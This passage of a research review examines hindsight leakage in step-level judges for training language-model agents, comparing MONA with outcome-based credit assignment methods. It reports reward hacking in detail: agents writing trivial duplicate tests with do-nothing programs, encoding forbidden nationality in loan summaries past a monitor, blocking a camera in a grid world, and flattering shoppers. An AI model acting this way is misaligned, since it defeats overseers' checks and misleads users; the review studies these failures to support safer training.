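Developers might also be able to improve the judge's foresight instead of giving it hindsight. At the 116 difficult moments, the researchers told the acting models to consider which parts of the task depended on others, giving the example that a mug needs heating before it goes on the table. The success rate rose from 41.7% to 58.3% for one version of Qwen and from 19.0% to 24.1% for JEV, but fell slightly for Decider v1.2. The researchers suggest that splitting the goal into ordered parts would work better than such reminders. Neither method requires knowing the result, so a developer could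 use both with a prefix judge, but the researchers tested the reminders only on acting models.

### Checking a judge against replays

A better-trained agent is only indirect evidence that the ratings were accurate. Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, measured what each action had contributed by going back and trying something else. The material was 50 ALFWorld episodes by an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B. At each decision, Zhang restored the environment, took the original action again and let the agent play on to the end, three times over. Four other actions that the agent might have chosen got the same treatment. The measured contribution of the original action is then

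its success rate − the average success rate of the alternatives

For example, if an action leads to success in two of its three replays and the alternatives do so in three of twelve, the action contributes 0.67 − 0.25 = 0.42. A single lucky ending counts for less than it would with a judge that has seen only that ending.

The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, read the whole episode and, unlike the judges in the previous study, was also told whether the agent had succeeded. It scored correct actions 1 and flawed ones 0, and could give −1 to at most one action that it considered the main reason the episode went wrong.

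The judge's scores matched the replays only loosely. The median rank correlation within an episode was 0.114 (95% interval 0.027 to 0.168), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The agreement was greater than chance in a test that shuffled the scores within each episode. An earlier version of the paper concluded that neither this judge nor the other scores it examined could do better than chance at identifying the actions that mattered. The latest version reports modest agreement for the judge, but does not establish that the judge's scores are a good guide to where the agent should have acted differently.

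Some of the disagreement comes from the replays, because three repetitions are too few to measure most effects. Only 24 of 1,768 contributions were clearly different from zero. Zhang later measured 172 decisions twice, using 16 repetitions per action each time, and the rank correlation between the two sets of measurements was only 0.33. In a simulation with a true correlation of about 0.25, the original procedure returned about 0.12. The judge may therefore have been better than its score of 0.114 suggests, though the simulation isn't enough to determine by how much.

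The judge's instructions probably lowered the figure too, because the judge had to identify which actions were correct, whereas the replays measured which actions changed the outcome. A correct action doesn't change the outcome if the agent would have succeeded or failed anyway. The study also can't show whether knowing the result made the ratings better or worse, since no judge rated the same actions from the prefix. It does suggest that a judge can read an entire episode, including the result, and still have only a rough idea of which steps affected the outcome.

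High agreement with replays would not prove that a judge was free of hindsight leakage, because replays measure a step's average effect on the outcome, which is also what ordinary RL rewards. A judge that matched the replays perfectly would train agents very well in ALFWorld, but it would also favour trivial tests wherever they raised the agent's score.

Zhang also trained agents on the judge's scores, using three random seeds. The agents completed 35.9%, 53.1% and 44.5% of the same 128 tasks, an average of 44.5%, compared with 44.0% for agents trained on outcomes alone. The training setup differed from that of Liu and colleagues, so this does not contradict their gains. But runs of the same method differed by as much as 17 points, so a four-point difference between single runs needs to be confirmed with repeated runs.

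### Removing the ending, or swapping it

Zhang did test the effect of hiding the ending, but on a different kind of step score. This score depends on the probability that the agent's own model assigns to an action when given the episode's outcome. Zhang computed it for 30 failed episodes, with and without a line that gave the outcome and the start of the final observation. Removing the line changed which action scored lowest in 13 of the 30 episodes, so the ending influenced the scores.

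It is uncertain whether hiding the ending from the judge improved its scores. When Zhang replaced the lowest-scored action with the most promising alternative, the agent succeeded in 6.5% of fresh replays if the judge had seen the ending and 7.3% if it had not. The interval for the difference ran from 5.0 points in favour of hiding the ending to 3.1 points in favour of showing it. A short training trial was also inconclusive. The agent whose scores used information about later events was 1.6 points ahead after three updates and 1.6 points behind after six. Rewards differed within only 7 of its 96 groups of attempts, so the scores had little opportunity to affect what it learned.

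Neither study showed a judge the same history and action with a good result in one case and a bad result in the other, as Baron and Hershey did with the bypass patient. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how much of a change in rating comes from better understanding and how much from the result itself.

At 14% of the measured decisions in Zhang's replays, repeating the original action from the same starting point led to different outcomes. ALFWorld is deterministic, so the differences come from the agent's later actions. A researcher could use these existing replays to show a judge one successful and one failed replay of the same action. Any consistent gap between the judge's two ratings of that action would measure hindsight leakage.

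## Training experiments in which approval depends on outcomes

Showing a judge the same action with a good result and a bad one would reveal how the judge reacts, but not what an agent learns from the ratings. Farquhar and colleagues tested what agents learn by training them in three environments, with MONA and with ordinary RL. In one environment, they also made approval depend on an outcome, and multi-step reward hacking came back even though the training was still myopic. This is the most direct evidence that outcome information can undo MONA's protection, but a formula rather than a judge scored the outcome.

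### Tests that any program can pass

In the test-driven development environment, an agent based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for it and then writes the program. A fixed language model rates the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The reward for the program is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length.

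Both kinds of training used these rewards. The only difference was that ordinary RL also credited the test-writing step with the program's later reward. Farquhar and colleagues ran each kind with ten random seeds and checked the programs against separate, high-quality tests.

The agents began to behave differently before either was clearly cheating. One problem asked for a function that capitalises the first and last letter of every word. After 300 to 400 training steps, the ordinary RL agent tested its function only on single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tried whole sentences. By about 500 steps, the ordinary RL agent was hacking its reward. For a problem about sorting numbers, it submitted a program that returned its input unchanged, along with ten copies of a single test that used an already sorted list. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function.

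The ordinary RL agents earned more of the measured reward, but the MONA agents did better on the separate tests. The MONA agents also tried multi-step hacks during training, but the training gave them no incentive to continue.

Several features of the environment encouraged the hack. Test quality counted only a tenth as much as the program's reward, so under ordinary RL, raising the pass rate by 10 percentage points increased the total reward as much as raising the test rating from 0 to 1. The length penalty favoured programs that did nothing. The researchers also told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it could already solve such problems and would otherwise have had little to learn. Both kinds of agent trained under these conditions, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't establish how often such hacks would arise elsewhere.

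Ordinary RL does not always settle on a multi-step hack. In another environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary RL to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices, but the agents tried several ways of coordinating and then returned to competitive bidding, as they did under MONA. The researchers suspected a problem with the training setup and left the environment out of their main results.

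### Loan decisions and a forbidden fact

The loan environment also has two steps. An agent based on the same model summarises an application, then accepts or rejects it after reading only the summary. A frozen model, which training does not change, checks the summary for references to nationality and deducts up to 1 point. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1.

The applications are invented, and the correct decision is always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Whether an applicant's income exceeds their expenses gives the right answer only 70% of the time. An agent that does not use nationality can therefore average at most

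0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

while one that uses it perfectly can average 1. The designers want the agent that scores 0.4, because it treats applicants more fairly.

Over five seeds, the ordinary RL agents scored above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor, while the MONA agents scored about 0.4. The higher scores suggested that the ordinary RL agents' summaries carried the forbidden information, so the researchers ran a causal test. They changed the nationality in each application and kept everything else the same, including which decision counted as correct. An agent that relies completely on nationality would then get every decision wrong, and its average score would fall from 1 to −1, a change of −2, while the score of an agent that ignores nationality would not change.

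The ordinary RL agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores hardly changed. Only the nationality had changed, so it must have influenced the ordinary RL agents' decisions. The test works even if nobody can spot anything wrong in the summaries.

The monitor itself had little effect. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and got much the same results. The monitor gave almost every summary the same score, so a MONA agent could learn very little from it about writing summaries. The loan results therefore show what happens when a later reward no longer affects an earlier step, but provide little evidence about how well an overseer's foresight can guide an agent.

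### Letting a frozen model finish the episode

For the experiment on outcome dependence, the researchers changed how they computed the approval of a summary. They gave the summary to a frozen model, let that model decide on the loan, and used the reward for its decision as the approval:

summary → frozen model's decision → approval of the summary

The agent still learned to make its own decision, but the reward for that decision did not count towards the summary. The training was as myopic as before.

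The agent soon learned to write summaries that carried the forbidden information, and the frozen model's decisions reflected it, although nobody had trained that model to detect it. When the researchers changed the applicants' nationality, the loan decisions changed too. This had not happened when the approval came from a language model that rated only the summary.

Farquhar and colleagues report the size of this effect only in a graph. The effect appears to be large but smaller than under ordinary RL, because the graph's scale is marked down to −1, compared with −2 in the graph for ordinary RL. Each decision that switches from right to wrong loses 2 points, so an average fall of 1 point would mean that about half of the decisions switched. A smaller effect would make sense, because a frozen model can't learn to make better use of the summaries.

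The agent's own later decision had no effect on the approval here, so it could not gain approval by working with its future self. It only had to learn what swayed the frozen model. A judge who reads the real episode sees the agent's own decision, so the agent could also learn to write summaries that suit its own way of deciding. That gives it more ways to hack, at least if the judge rewards the result as strongly as the formula did.

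A judge might not give the same approval as the formula in this experiment. The formula's approval consisted entirely of the reward for the outcome (w = 1), whereas a judge who sees a result will usually still give some weight to the action itself. The formula also only compared the decision with a biased answer key. A language model that read the application, the summary and the decision might have noticed that something was wrong.

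Letting overseers see outcomes could also help prevent hacks that take only one step. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed reducing sycophancy by showing overseers the simulated outcome of a model's answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that for future superhuman systems it will be safer to give feedback without hindsight and deal with single-step hacks by other means.

### How much coordination the hack needed

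If a summary can sway a model that was never trained to read it, the hack may not need two coordinated steps at all. To check this for ordinary RL, the researchers gave the agent's summaries to a frozen model and calculated how much better the agent did with them:

(agent's reward − frozen model's reward) / agent's reward

For example, if the agent earns 0.4 and the frozen model earns 0.2, the agent's advantage is 50%. The MONA agents' advantage was about this size. Their summaries were neutral, so learning to make good decisions accounted for much of their success.

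The ordinary RL agents had a small advantage at first, but by the end of training it was about as large as that of the MONA agents. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the ordinary agents first found a hack that worked on almost any reader, then a better one that relied on the agent learning to interpret its own summaries. The later summaries were less useful to the frozen model. The advantage alone would not prove this conclusion, since the MONA agents had a similar advantage without hacking.

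The researchers call the early hack single-step, and approval from a frozen model can reward only single-step hacks, yet they describe the result as the return of multi-step hacking. Both descriptions are partly justified, because the reward depended on a summary and a decision, but the agent had to learn only how to write the summary. The approval rose because of a decision made after the summary, which is what matters for hindsight leakage.

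### Inaccurate foresight in a grid world

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4×4 grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box earns 1 point, each move costs 0.01, and the episode ends after 50 moves or as soon as a camera sees a box go in. The designers want the agent to push in one box. It can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

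Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval from an ideal policy that pushes in exactly one box. An action's approval depended on how well that policy could do from the resulting state. This overseer had perfect foresight and, in effect, knew that the second box was unwanted, which real overseers may not know.

Agents trained with MONA, which uses a horizon of one step, never learned to block the camera. More agents learned to block it as the researchers counted rewards from more future steps. The researchers then added random errors to the approval. With larger errors, agents failed the task more often and needed a longer horizon to do well, but even with large errors they performed strongly without hacking at some horizon. Agents trained without approval also needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but they hacked less than agents trained with very noisy approval.

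These errors were unrelated to the agent's later actions, so they gave it no reason to arrange a particular result. The approval in the loan experiment could be perfectly accurate about the measured reward and still cause hacking, because the agent could influence the decision it was based on. A developer who finds that foresight ratings are noisy may want to make them more accurate by showing the judge the results. The noise makes agents less capable, but showing the judge the results could make them hack instead.

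A further experiment started with a neural network that always blocked the camera. MONA trained it to stop in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. MONA can therefore remove a hack that an agent has already learned, as well as keep agents from discovering one. It still can't guarantee that they won't hack, because the preparation for a hack may look useful in its own right.

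### Learned approval and very short training

Heath took up the question of how approval should be constructed, using Camera Dropbox. For the comparison between ordinary RL and MONA with exact approval, Heath used results that the MONA researchers had released instead of repeating the long training runs. The figures for learned approval come from Heath's own best run:

| Agent | Training steps | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
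|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | about 1,000,000 | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | about 1,000,000 | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 1,536 | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath learned an approval function by training two simple classifiers on sampled episodes. For any action, one estimated the probability that the episode would end in the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it would end in a hack. The action's approval was the first probability minus the second.

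None of the agents with learned approval showed strong reward hacking, but they also learned very little. In the best run, only 11.9% of episodes ended as intended and none ended in a hack, so about 88% must have failed. The average true return was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 an agent would score by using all 50 moves without achieving anything.

Blocking the camera and then pushing in two boxes is harder than pushing in one. An agent that rarely pushes in one box has hardly had a chance to discover the hack, and this one trained for only about 1/650 as many steps as the agents in the comparison. Longer training might have made it competent, taught it to hack, or both. Heath acknowledges this, and also that most of the configurations ran with only one seed. An ordinary RL agent stopped after 1,536 steps would be a better comparison than one trained for a million. If that agent didn't hack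 either, the absence of hacking would not be evidence about the effect of approval.

Even with full training, the experiment would not test hindsight leakage directly, because the classifiers rated each new action without seeing what it led to. They had learned only from the outcomes of earlier episodes and from examples labelled as hacks. Those labels let them penalise the hack explicitly, whereas MONA is meant for cases where nobody can provide such labels.

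### What nobody has trained yet

In these experiments, approval depended on outcomes through either a frozen model's decision or classifiers trained on past episodes. Neither study trained an agent on ratings from a language model that had seen the real response to the agent's action, and no 2026 study appears to have tested whether such ratings bring back multi-step hacking.

Some experiments come close. Liu and colleagues varied what the judge saw, but they also rewarded the outcome directly. *ClawGUI* (2026) also rewards the outcome directly, and its judge sees the screen before and after each action.

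One setting in *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), used to train personal assistants, is closer to the missing experiment. A judge reads each reply together with the user's next message (k = 1), and there is no separate reward for finishing the task. The researchers measured how quickly the assistants adapted to simulated users' preferences, such as a teacher's wish for friendly comments. They did not compare this judge with one that saw only the reply, or look for hacks that span several turns.

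### An experiment that would settle more

The test-driven development environment would suit the missing experiment well, because ordinary RL is known to produce a hack there and separate tests can expose it. Researchers could train every agent myopically, except for one group with ordinary RL, and change only what the judge sees before it rates the agent's tests:

| Reward for writing the tests | What it would reveal |
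|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | Whether agents can discover the hack in the time available |
| Judge reads only the tests (k = 0) | How well foresight ratings train the agent |
| Judge also sees that the tests were saved (k = 1) | Whether a response without the final result matters |
| Judge also reads the program and its real test results (k = 2) | Whether seeing the results brings the hack back |
| Judge reads the program with randomly chosen test results | Whether any change comes from the results or just from the extra text |

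The judge, the question and the rating scale should be the same in every condition. Each condition would need several seeds and enough training for the ordinary RL agents to start hacking. The main measure would be how well the programs do on the separate tests compared with the agent's own tests.

Showing the judge the program and its test results could increase or reduce hacking. A judge that sees a program pass ten tests may rate the tests more highly. But if it also sees that the program merely returns its input, it may detect how weak the tests are, and showing the program would then protect against hacking. Adding a condition in which the judge sees only how many tests passed would help separate these effects.

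Before training, the researchers could also measure how much weight the judge gives to results. They would take one set of tests, pair it with a program that passes and a program that fails, and ask for a rating each time. With ratings from 0 to 1, the average gap is an estimate of w. If weak tests have a foresight rating that is lower by g, but raise the pass rate by d, they should earn the higher average rating once

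w > g / (g + d)

In the earlier example, this threshold was 0.44. The researchers would have to measure d again during training, because it changes as the agent gets better at programming. If agents started to hack when their judges passed this threshold, developers could test a judge with little effort before using it. Otherwise, the simple weighted average would leave out something about how judges use results.

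In a second test, using the loan environment, a judge could rate each summary after seeing the agent's real decision and whether it was correct, and the researchers could then change the applicants' nationality as before. It would be especially useful to compare a judge that knows nationality must not influence the decision with one that knows only the score. Overseers will not always know which shortcuts to forbid, so a judge that catches only the shortcut it was warned about would offer limited protection.

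## Published training methods that show judges the results

Most researchers who score an agent's individual steps don't want to hide results from the judge. They use ordinary RL to make the agent succeed more often, and they treat the result as the best evidence of which steps mattered. Strictly speaking, hindsight leakage can't occur in their schemes, because the schemes aren't meant to reward foresight alone. It becomes a problem when a developer reuses one of their judges, labels or prompts for myopic training. Some of these contain information about results that is easy to miss.

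### Why developers look back

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, published between January 2024 and July 2026. Hindsight is appealing partly because an agent's actions are hard to check as they happen. A checker can often tell whether one line of mathematics follows from the last, but whether a web search was a good idea depends on what it returns, which nobody knows until the agent has run it.

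The survey places four methods in a group that uses hindsight or counterfactuals: HCAPO, C3, CCPO and CriticSearch. In CriticSearch, a language model reads the whole episode and the correct answer before it rates each search. The judge in SWEET-RL, which the survey covers elsewhere, also sees the correct answer and the rest of the episode. MONA's rule would allow an overseer to know the correct answer, because that knowledge doesn't come from observing the action's results, but would not allow the overseer to read what happened next.

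These five methods are a small share of the 56 that Zhang's survey counts as core credit assignment methods, and the survey omits at least one hindsight method, HISR, from March 2026. It counts a method as core only if the method changes how an outcome-based signal is divided among actions. Results therefore influence the step rewards in all 56, but in most of them no judge sees the results.

The survey also points out a weakness in most current methods. They credit actions by their outcomes and do not try to tell whether an action that looks bad afterwards was a poor decision, the best choice on incomplete information, or sensible exploration that found nothing.

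### How likely was the action, given the result?

Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced hindsight credit assignment in 2019, before language-model agents existed. The method compares two probabilities of the same action:

ρ = h(aₜ | sₜ, z) / π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π is the probability that the agent takes action aₜ in state sₜ, and h is the probability that it took that action given that outcome z followed. The method multiplies the later reward by h/π, so an action gets extra credit if it is more likely given z than it was beforehand.

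Take the agent that writes tests and then a program, and suppose it writes thorough and trivial tests equally often. Its code passes the thorough tests half the time and the trivial ones always. Of every three episodes that end in a pass, two began with trivial tests, so the ratios for a pass are

trivial: (2/3) / (1/2) = 1.33

thorough: (1/3) / (1/2) = 0.67

By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals the action's own success rate divided by the average success rate. Here the ratio is 1/0.75 for trivial tests and 0.5/0.75 for thorough ones. A perfectly estimated ratio therefore measures what ordinary RL already rewards, the action's average effect on the measured outcome. Its advantage is that it can immediately give different credit to the useful and useless actions in one successful episode, while the outcome alone separates them only over many episodes. But in this example it also gives trivial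 tests twice as much credit as thorough ones.

### HCAPO puts the outcome into the prompt

The original method needs a separate model to estimate h. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the agent's own language model instead. Their method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to the action the agent took. The model only scores existing text, so this step takes about 8.3% of training time.

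HCAPO divides an action's score by the average score of all the actions in the same episode, rather than by the action's earlier probability, which Tan and colleagues consider impractical to compute for free text. It limits this ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2 and multiplies it by the episode's discounted reward. It then standardises the result and adds it to the usual GRPO signal. A failed episode earns a reward of zero, so the ratio makes a difference only in successful ones.

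Tan and colleagues trained two sizes of the model Qwen2.5 with three random seeds each. The agents completed these shares of the tasks:

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (outcome only) | 72.8% | 56.8% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 68.5% | 91.4% | 73.8% |

HCAPO's gains over GRPO are large. In WebShop, HCAPO agents also took about 5.8 steps per task, compared with 7.8 for GRPO agents. But GiGPO, which compares actions that different attempts took from the same state, does almost as well without putting any outcome into a prompt. HCAPO leads GiGPO by 0.3 to 3.5 points, while HCAPO's own results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.0 to 4.1. These results show that crediting steps separately helps a great deal, but they are much weaker evidence that hindsight is the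 best way to do it.

Tan and colleagues also varied the weight of the hindsight term. With the smaller model in ALFWorld, success rose from 72.8% without the term to 79.7%, 84.4% and 87.0% as the weight increased. The test didn't include a version that kept the scoring but left the outcome out of the prompt, so it's unclear how much knowing the outcome contributed.

The altered denominator is a reason for doubt. Suppose an episode has two actions. The model gives the first a probability of 0.9 whether or not it knows the outcome, so the true ratio is 1. Knowing the outcome raises the second from 0.2 to 0.6, a true ratio of 3. The average hindsight score is 0.75, so HCAPO's ratios, before a step that compresses the scores, are

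first: 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2

second: 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8

The order is now reversed, so an action that was obvious all along gets the most credit and the one the outcome showed to be important gets the least. HCAPO may therefore work partly by reinforcing confident actions in successful episodes.

The model tended to undervalue preparatory actions such as walking to a place or opening something, so Tan and colleagues tried an optional addition that averages each action's hindsight value with that of the next action. This raised the larger model's success in ALFWorld from 91.4% to 96.9% but barely changed the smaller model's. The addition would be especially awkward in myopic training because it credits a step for what the next step achieved, and myopic training removes that link.

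### HISR restores hidden actions

In *HISR*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a separate hindsight model. They hide one of the agent's responses in a recorded episode and train the model to restore it from everything before and after it. The importance of a response is its probability under the hindsight model divided by its probability under the agent, averaged over the words. This ratio is closer to the original formula than HCAPO's.

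The importance scores adjust a second set of rewards. GPT-4o divides each episode into segments with one subgoal each, and a reward model shares out the final score among them. In one example, the agent has to clean a bowl and put it in the fridge. The reward model gives 0.681 to the last segment, putting the bowl away, and 0.118 to finding and picking up the bowl. After the adjustment, these rewards become 0.589 and 0.205.

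Lu and colleagues tested the method in ALFWorld, WebShop and VirtualHome, another simulated household. They also removed the hindsight adjustment while keeping the rest, a more direct test than HCAPO's:

| Method | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest earlier method (SPA) | 79.1 | 53.4 | 64.1 |
| HISR without hindsight | 80.6 | 55.1 | 63.7 |
| HISR | 83.6 | 59.1 | 69.1 |

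The adjustment adds between 3.0 and 5.4 points. The ALFWorld percentages are consistent with a test set of 134 tasks, so the difference there is four tasks. The increase across all three environments is better evidence for the adjustment than any single figure.

It is less certain that the ratio measures an action's contribution to success. When the agent picks up the bowl, the environment replies that the agent has picked up the bowl, so a model that sees the reply can easily restore the command. It could restore a useless command just as easily, and the ratio would then be highest for whatever the agent was least likely to do. The agent's written reasoning is also part of the hidden response and is harder to restore, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

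A developer can't adapt either method to a foresight scheme by hiding the outcome, and would need a different judge instead. In the original formula, h without the outcome is π, so the ratio is always 1.

### Step labels made from rollouts

HCAPO and HISR use results openly, but step labels can contain the same information even when the judge sees no result. Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method for mathematical reasoning, labels a step by having a model continue from it several times. According to Zhang's survey, the step counts as correct if enough of these continuations, or rollouts, reach the right answer.

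*STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge on labels of this kind. The simplest version labels a step good if at least one rollout from it succeeds. Other versions also use the change in success rate, because the simple rule gives the same label to a step that raises the rate from 10% to 50% and one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. The judge reads the problem, the earlier steps and the new step, writes out its reasoning, and gives a verdict. In training, it receives a reward of 1 when the verdict matches the label.

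This judge has a window of k = 0, so its prompt contains no results. But it was trained to predict which steps lead to right answers when a particular model continues from them. If someone trained a judge the same way for the testing example, every rollout from trivial tests would end in a pass, and the judge would learn to approve of trivial tests.

Its ratings wouldn't depend on whether this particular episode went well, so they would be less affected by luck. But they would still reflect the action's average effect on the measured outcome, so the agent would still have a reason to hack that measure. Farquhar and colleagues place approval based on rollouts near the unsafe end of their list.

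A developer could close this route by training the judge on labels from people or models that assessed each step without knowing its outcome. Having a different model produce the rollouts would help less, as the loan experiment with the frozen model showed. The developer could also score the rollouts by something the agent can't influence, such as separate high-quality tests. The judge would still learn from outcomes, but they would be worth pursuing.

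Mathematics problems with known answers already meet that last condition, though the labels are still crude. Suppose a bad step leaves a 10% chance of reaching the right answer and the developer runs 16 rollouts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81

so under the simplest rule the bad step would usually get a good label.

### Scoring every step in one prompt

A developer can also show a judge the results by accident when trying to make fewer requests. If the judge receives the whole episode in one request and scores every action, rather than scoring each action in a separate request, it can see the observations that followed an action while rating it.

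*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used this format to test 20 language models as step judges. The benchmark contains 1,000 episodes in which agents use tools such as search engines and command lines. Human annotators labelled each of the 8,509 actions +1 if it was correct and useful, 0 if it was neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. The best judge, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with 81.6% of the labels.

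The prompt tells the judge to avoid hindsight bias and to use only the information available at each point. Fischhoff's students could not follow such an instruction, and the newer models that Jhang tested may have overcorrected. The prompt's other rules also conflict with this instruction. An incorrect statement may count as neutral if nothing later relies on it but otherwise counts as harmful, so the judge has to read later steps to score it. As in the case of the identical cabinets, the score for a reasonable tool call can also depend on its result. The call typically gets 0 if it times out but could get +1 if it works.

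The surest remedy is to send the judge a separate request for each action, containing only that action and the history before it. This takes more requests, but because the histories overlap, software that stores the processed text can avoid much of the repeated work. The developer can instead use a single session, revealing the episode one response at a time and saving each rating before adding the next response. The judge then rates each action knowing only the results the agent had seen by that point. With either remedy, the developer would also have to delete the rules that require looking ahead.

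### What the annotators saw

A judge can't be freer of hindsight than the labels used to train or test it. Fan and colleagues don't explicitly say that their annotators saw the tool results when labelling a step, but the label definitions make little sense unless they did. For example, a step can be labelled neutral because a valid web address returned an error, which an annotator could not know from the request alone. The annotators also had official solutions and suggested labels from three language models.

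Two people labelled each episode, and they agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Fan and colleagues had a separate group label 100 episodes without the suggested labels, to check whether the suggestions had swayed the original labellers. The new labels matched the originals 84.06% of the time. No group labelled the steps with the results hidden, so how much seeing the results influenced the labels is unknown.

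The labels follow the outcome closely. In episodes based on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, 82.3% of the steps in successful episodes were labelled correct, compared with 25.5% in failed ones. Much of this gap must reflect real differences in the quality of the steps, because bad steps cause failures. A rule that gives −1 to later steps that depend on an error also widens the gap. Outcome bias may add to it, but these figures can't separate the three effects.

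This matters when the benchmark is used to choose a judge for foresight ratings, because a judge loses a point for approving a sensible request if the page happened to be down. Training on the labels would teach a judge to mark such requests as wrong. When Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of the episodes, its agreement with the labels on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%.

Annotators could instead rate each action before seeing its result and again afterwards. The first rating would suit a foresight judge, and the second would suit methods that use hindsight. The difference between the two would measure how much the result changed the annotators' judgment.

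### Success measures that people can trust

HCAPO, HISR and StepWiser train or test models on tasks where success is easy to define, such as putting a clean bowl in the fridge, buying an item that matches a request, or solving a mathematics problem. Liu and colleagues' gains from full-trajectory ratings also came on tasks of this kind. Leakage does no visible harm when success is measured this way. These experiments are good evidence that hindsight helps to train capable agents, but they can't show what it does when an agent can influence its own score.

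Tan and colleagues want HCAPO's hindsight term to pick out the few "breakthrough" actions on which success depends. If an agent succeeds by hacking, the step that sets up the hack is one of these actions. In the testing example, that step would be writing trivial tests, and a better method of credit assignment would find and reinforce it sooner.

Some of this literature addresses reward hacking. According to Zhang's survey, a method called PURE values a step by the lowest reward that follows instead of the sum, so that high-scoring steps can't make up for an error. But PURE still scores a step by what comes after it, so a hack that scores well at every later step would pass.

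### Hindsight as a protection against flattery

The strongest case for hindsight comes from work on users' first impressions, which are an unreliable reward. Liang and colleagues proposed Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), which shows overseers simulated outcomes, to address a problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train chatbots on people's ratings. Someone who rates advice as soon as they read it has to guess how well it will work out, and the advice can distort that guess. For example, an assistant that wrongly tells a shopper that a television has a certain feature may earn a high rating because the shopper expects to be happy with the television.

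RLHS has a language model simulate what happens after the reply, such as the shopper buying the television and finding the feature missing. The rater sees this before giving feedback. Liang and colleagues used two common algorithms to train assistants this way and compared them with assistants trained on immediate feedback. In a study with human users, people who consulted the RLHS assistants achieved their goals more often and were more satisfied, even though all the hindsight in training was simulated.

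The result reverses the usual worry about hindsight, because here an agent can manipulate the foresight rating, and seeing the consequences exposes the manipulation. MONA does not protect against this manipulation.

Farquhar and colleagues replied that RLHS addresses single-step reward hacking but, in doing so, allows multi-step reward hacking. When an action's rating depends on its consequences, an agent can get a higher rating by arranging consequences that look good.

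How well this reply works depends on who acts in the simulated future. If the assistant gives one answer and then only the shopper acts, the assistant has no second step in which to complete a hack. The rater sees the consequences of a single action, much as in Shah's recommendation to show the overseer one response. The assistant might still learn which answers lead the simulator to predict a happy customer, as the agent in the loan experiment learned what influenced a frozen model, but MONA would not prevent that one-step hack either.

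The objection is much stronger when the simulated future includes more of the assistant's own actions. In a long conversation, an assistant could persuade a shopper that a feature doesn't matter and later recommend a television without it. The simulated shopper might be content, and a rater who saw that would approve of both steps.

Hindsight also exposes only the faults that appear within the simulated period. A buyer may notice a missing feature on the first evening, while a false claim about how long the television will last could take years to disprove. If the simulation stops after a week, that claim still gets a good rating.

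Liang and colleagues showed a benefit to real users, in a setting where the main danger was a misleading answer. Farquhar and colleagues showed that approval based on outcomes can bring hacking back, but in an artificial loan task where a formula gave the outcome full weight. A developer whose agent both carries out long tasks and reports to a user faces both dangers. The developer could have a judge rate the intermediate steps from the prefix alone, and rate the final report after seeing a simulation in which only the user acts.
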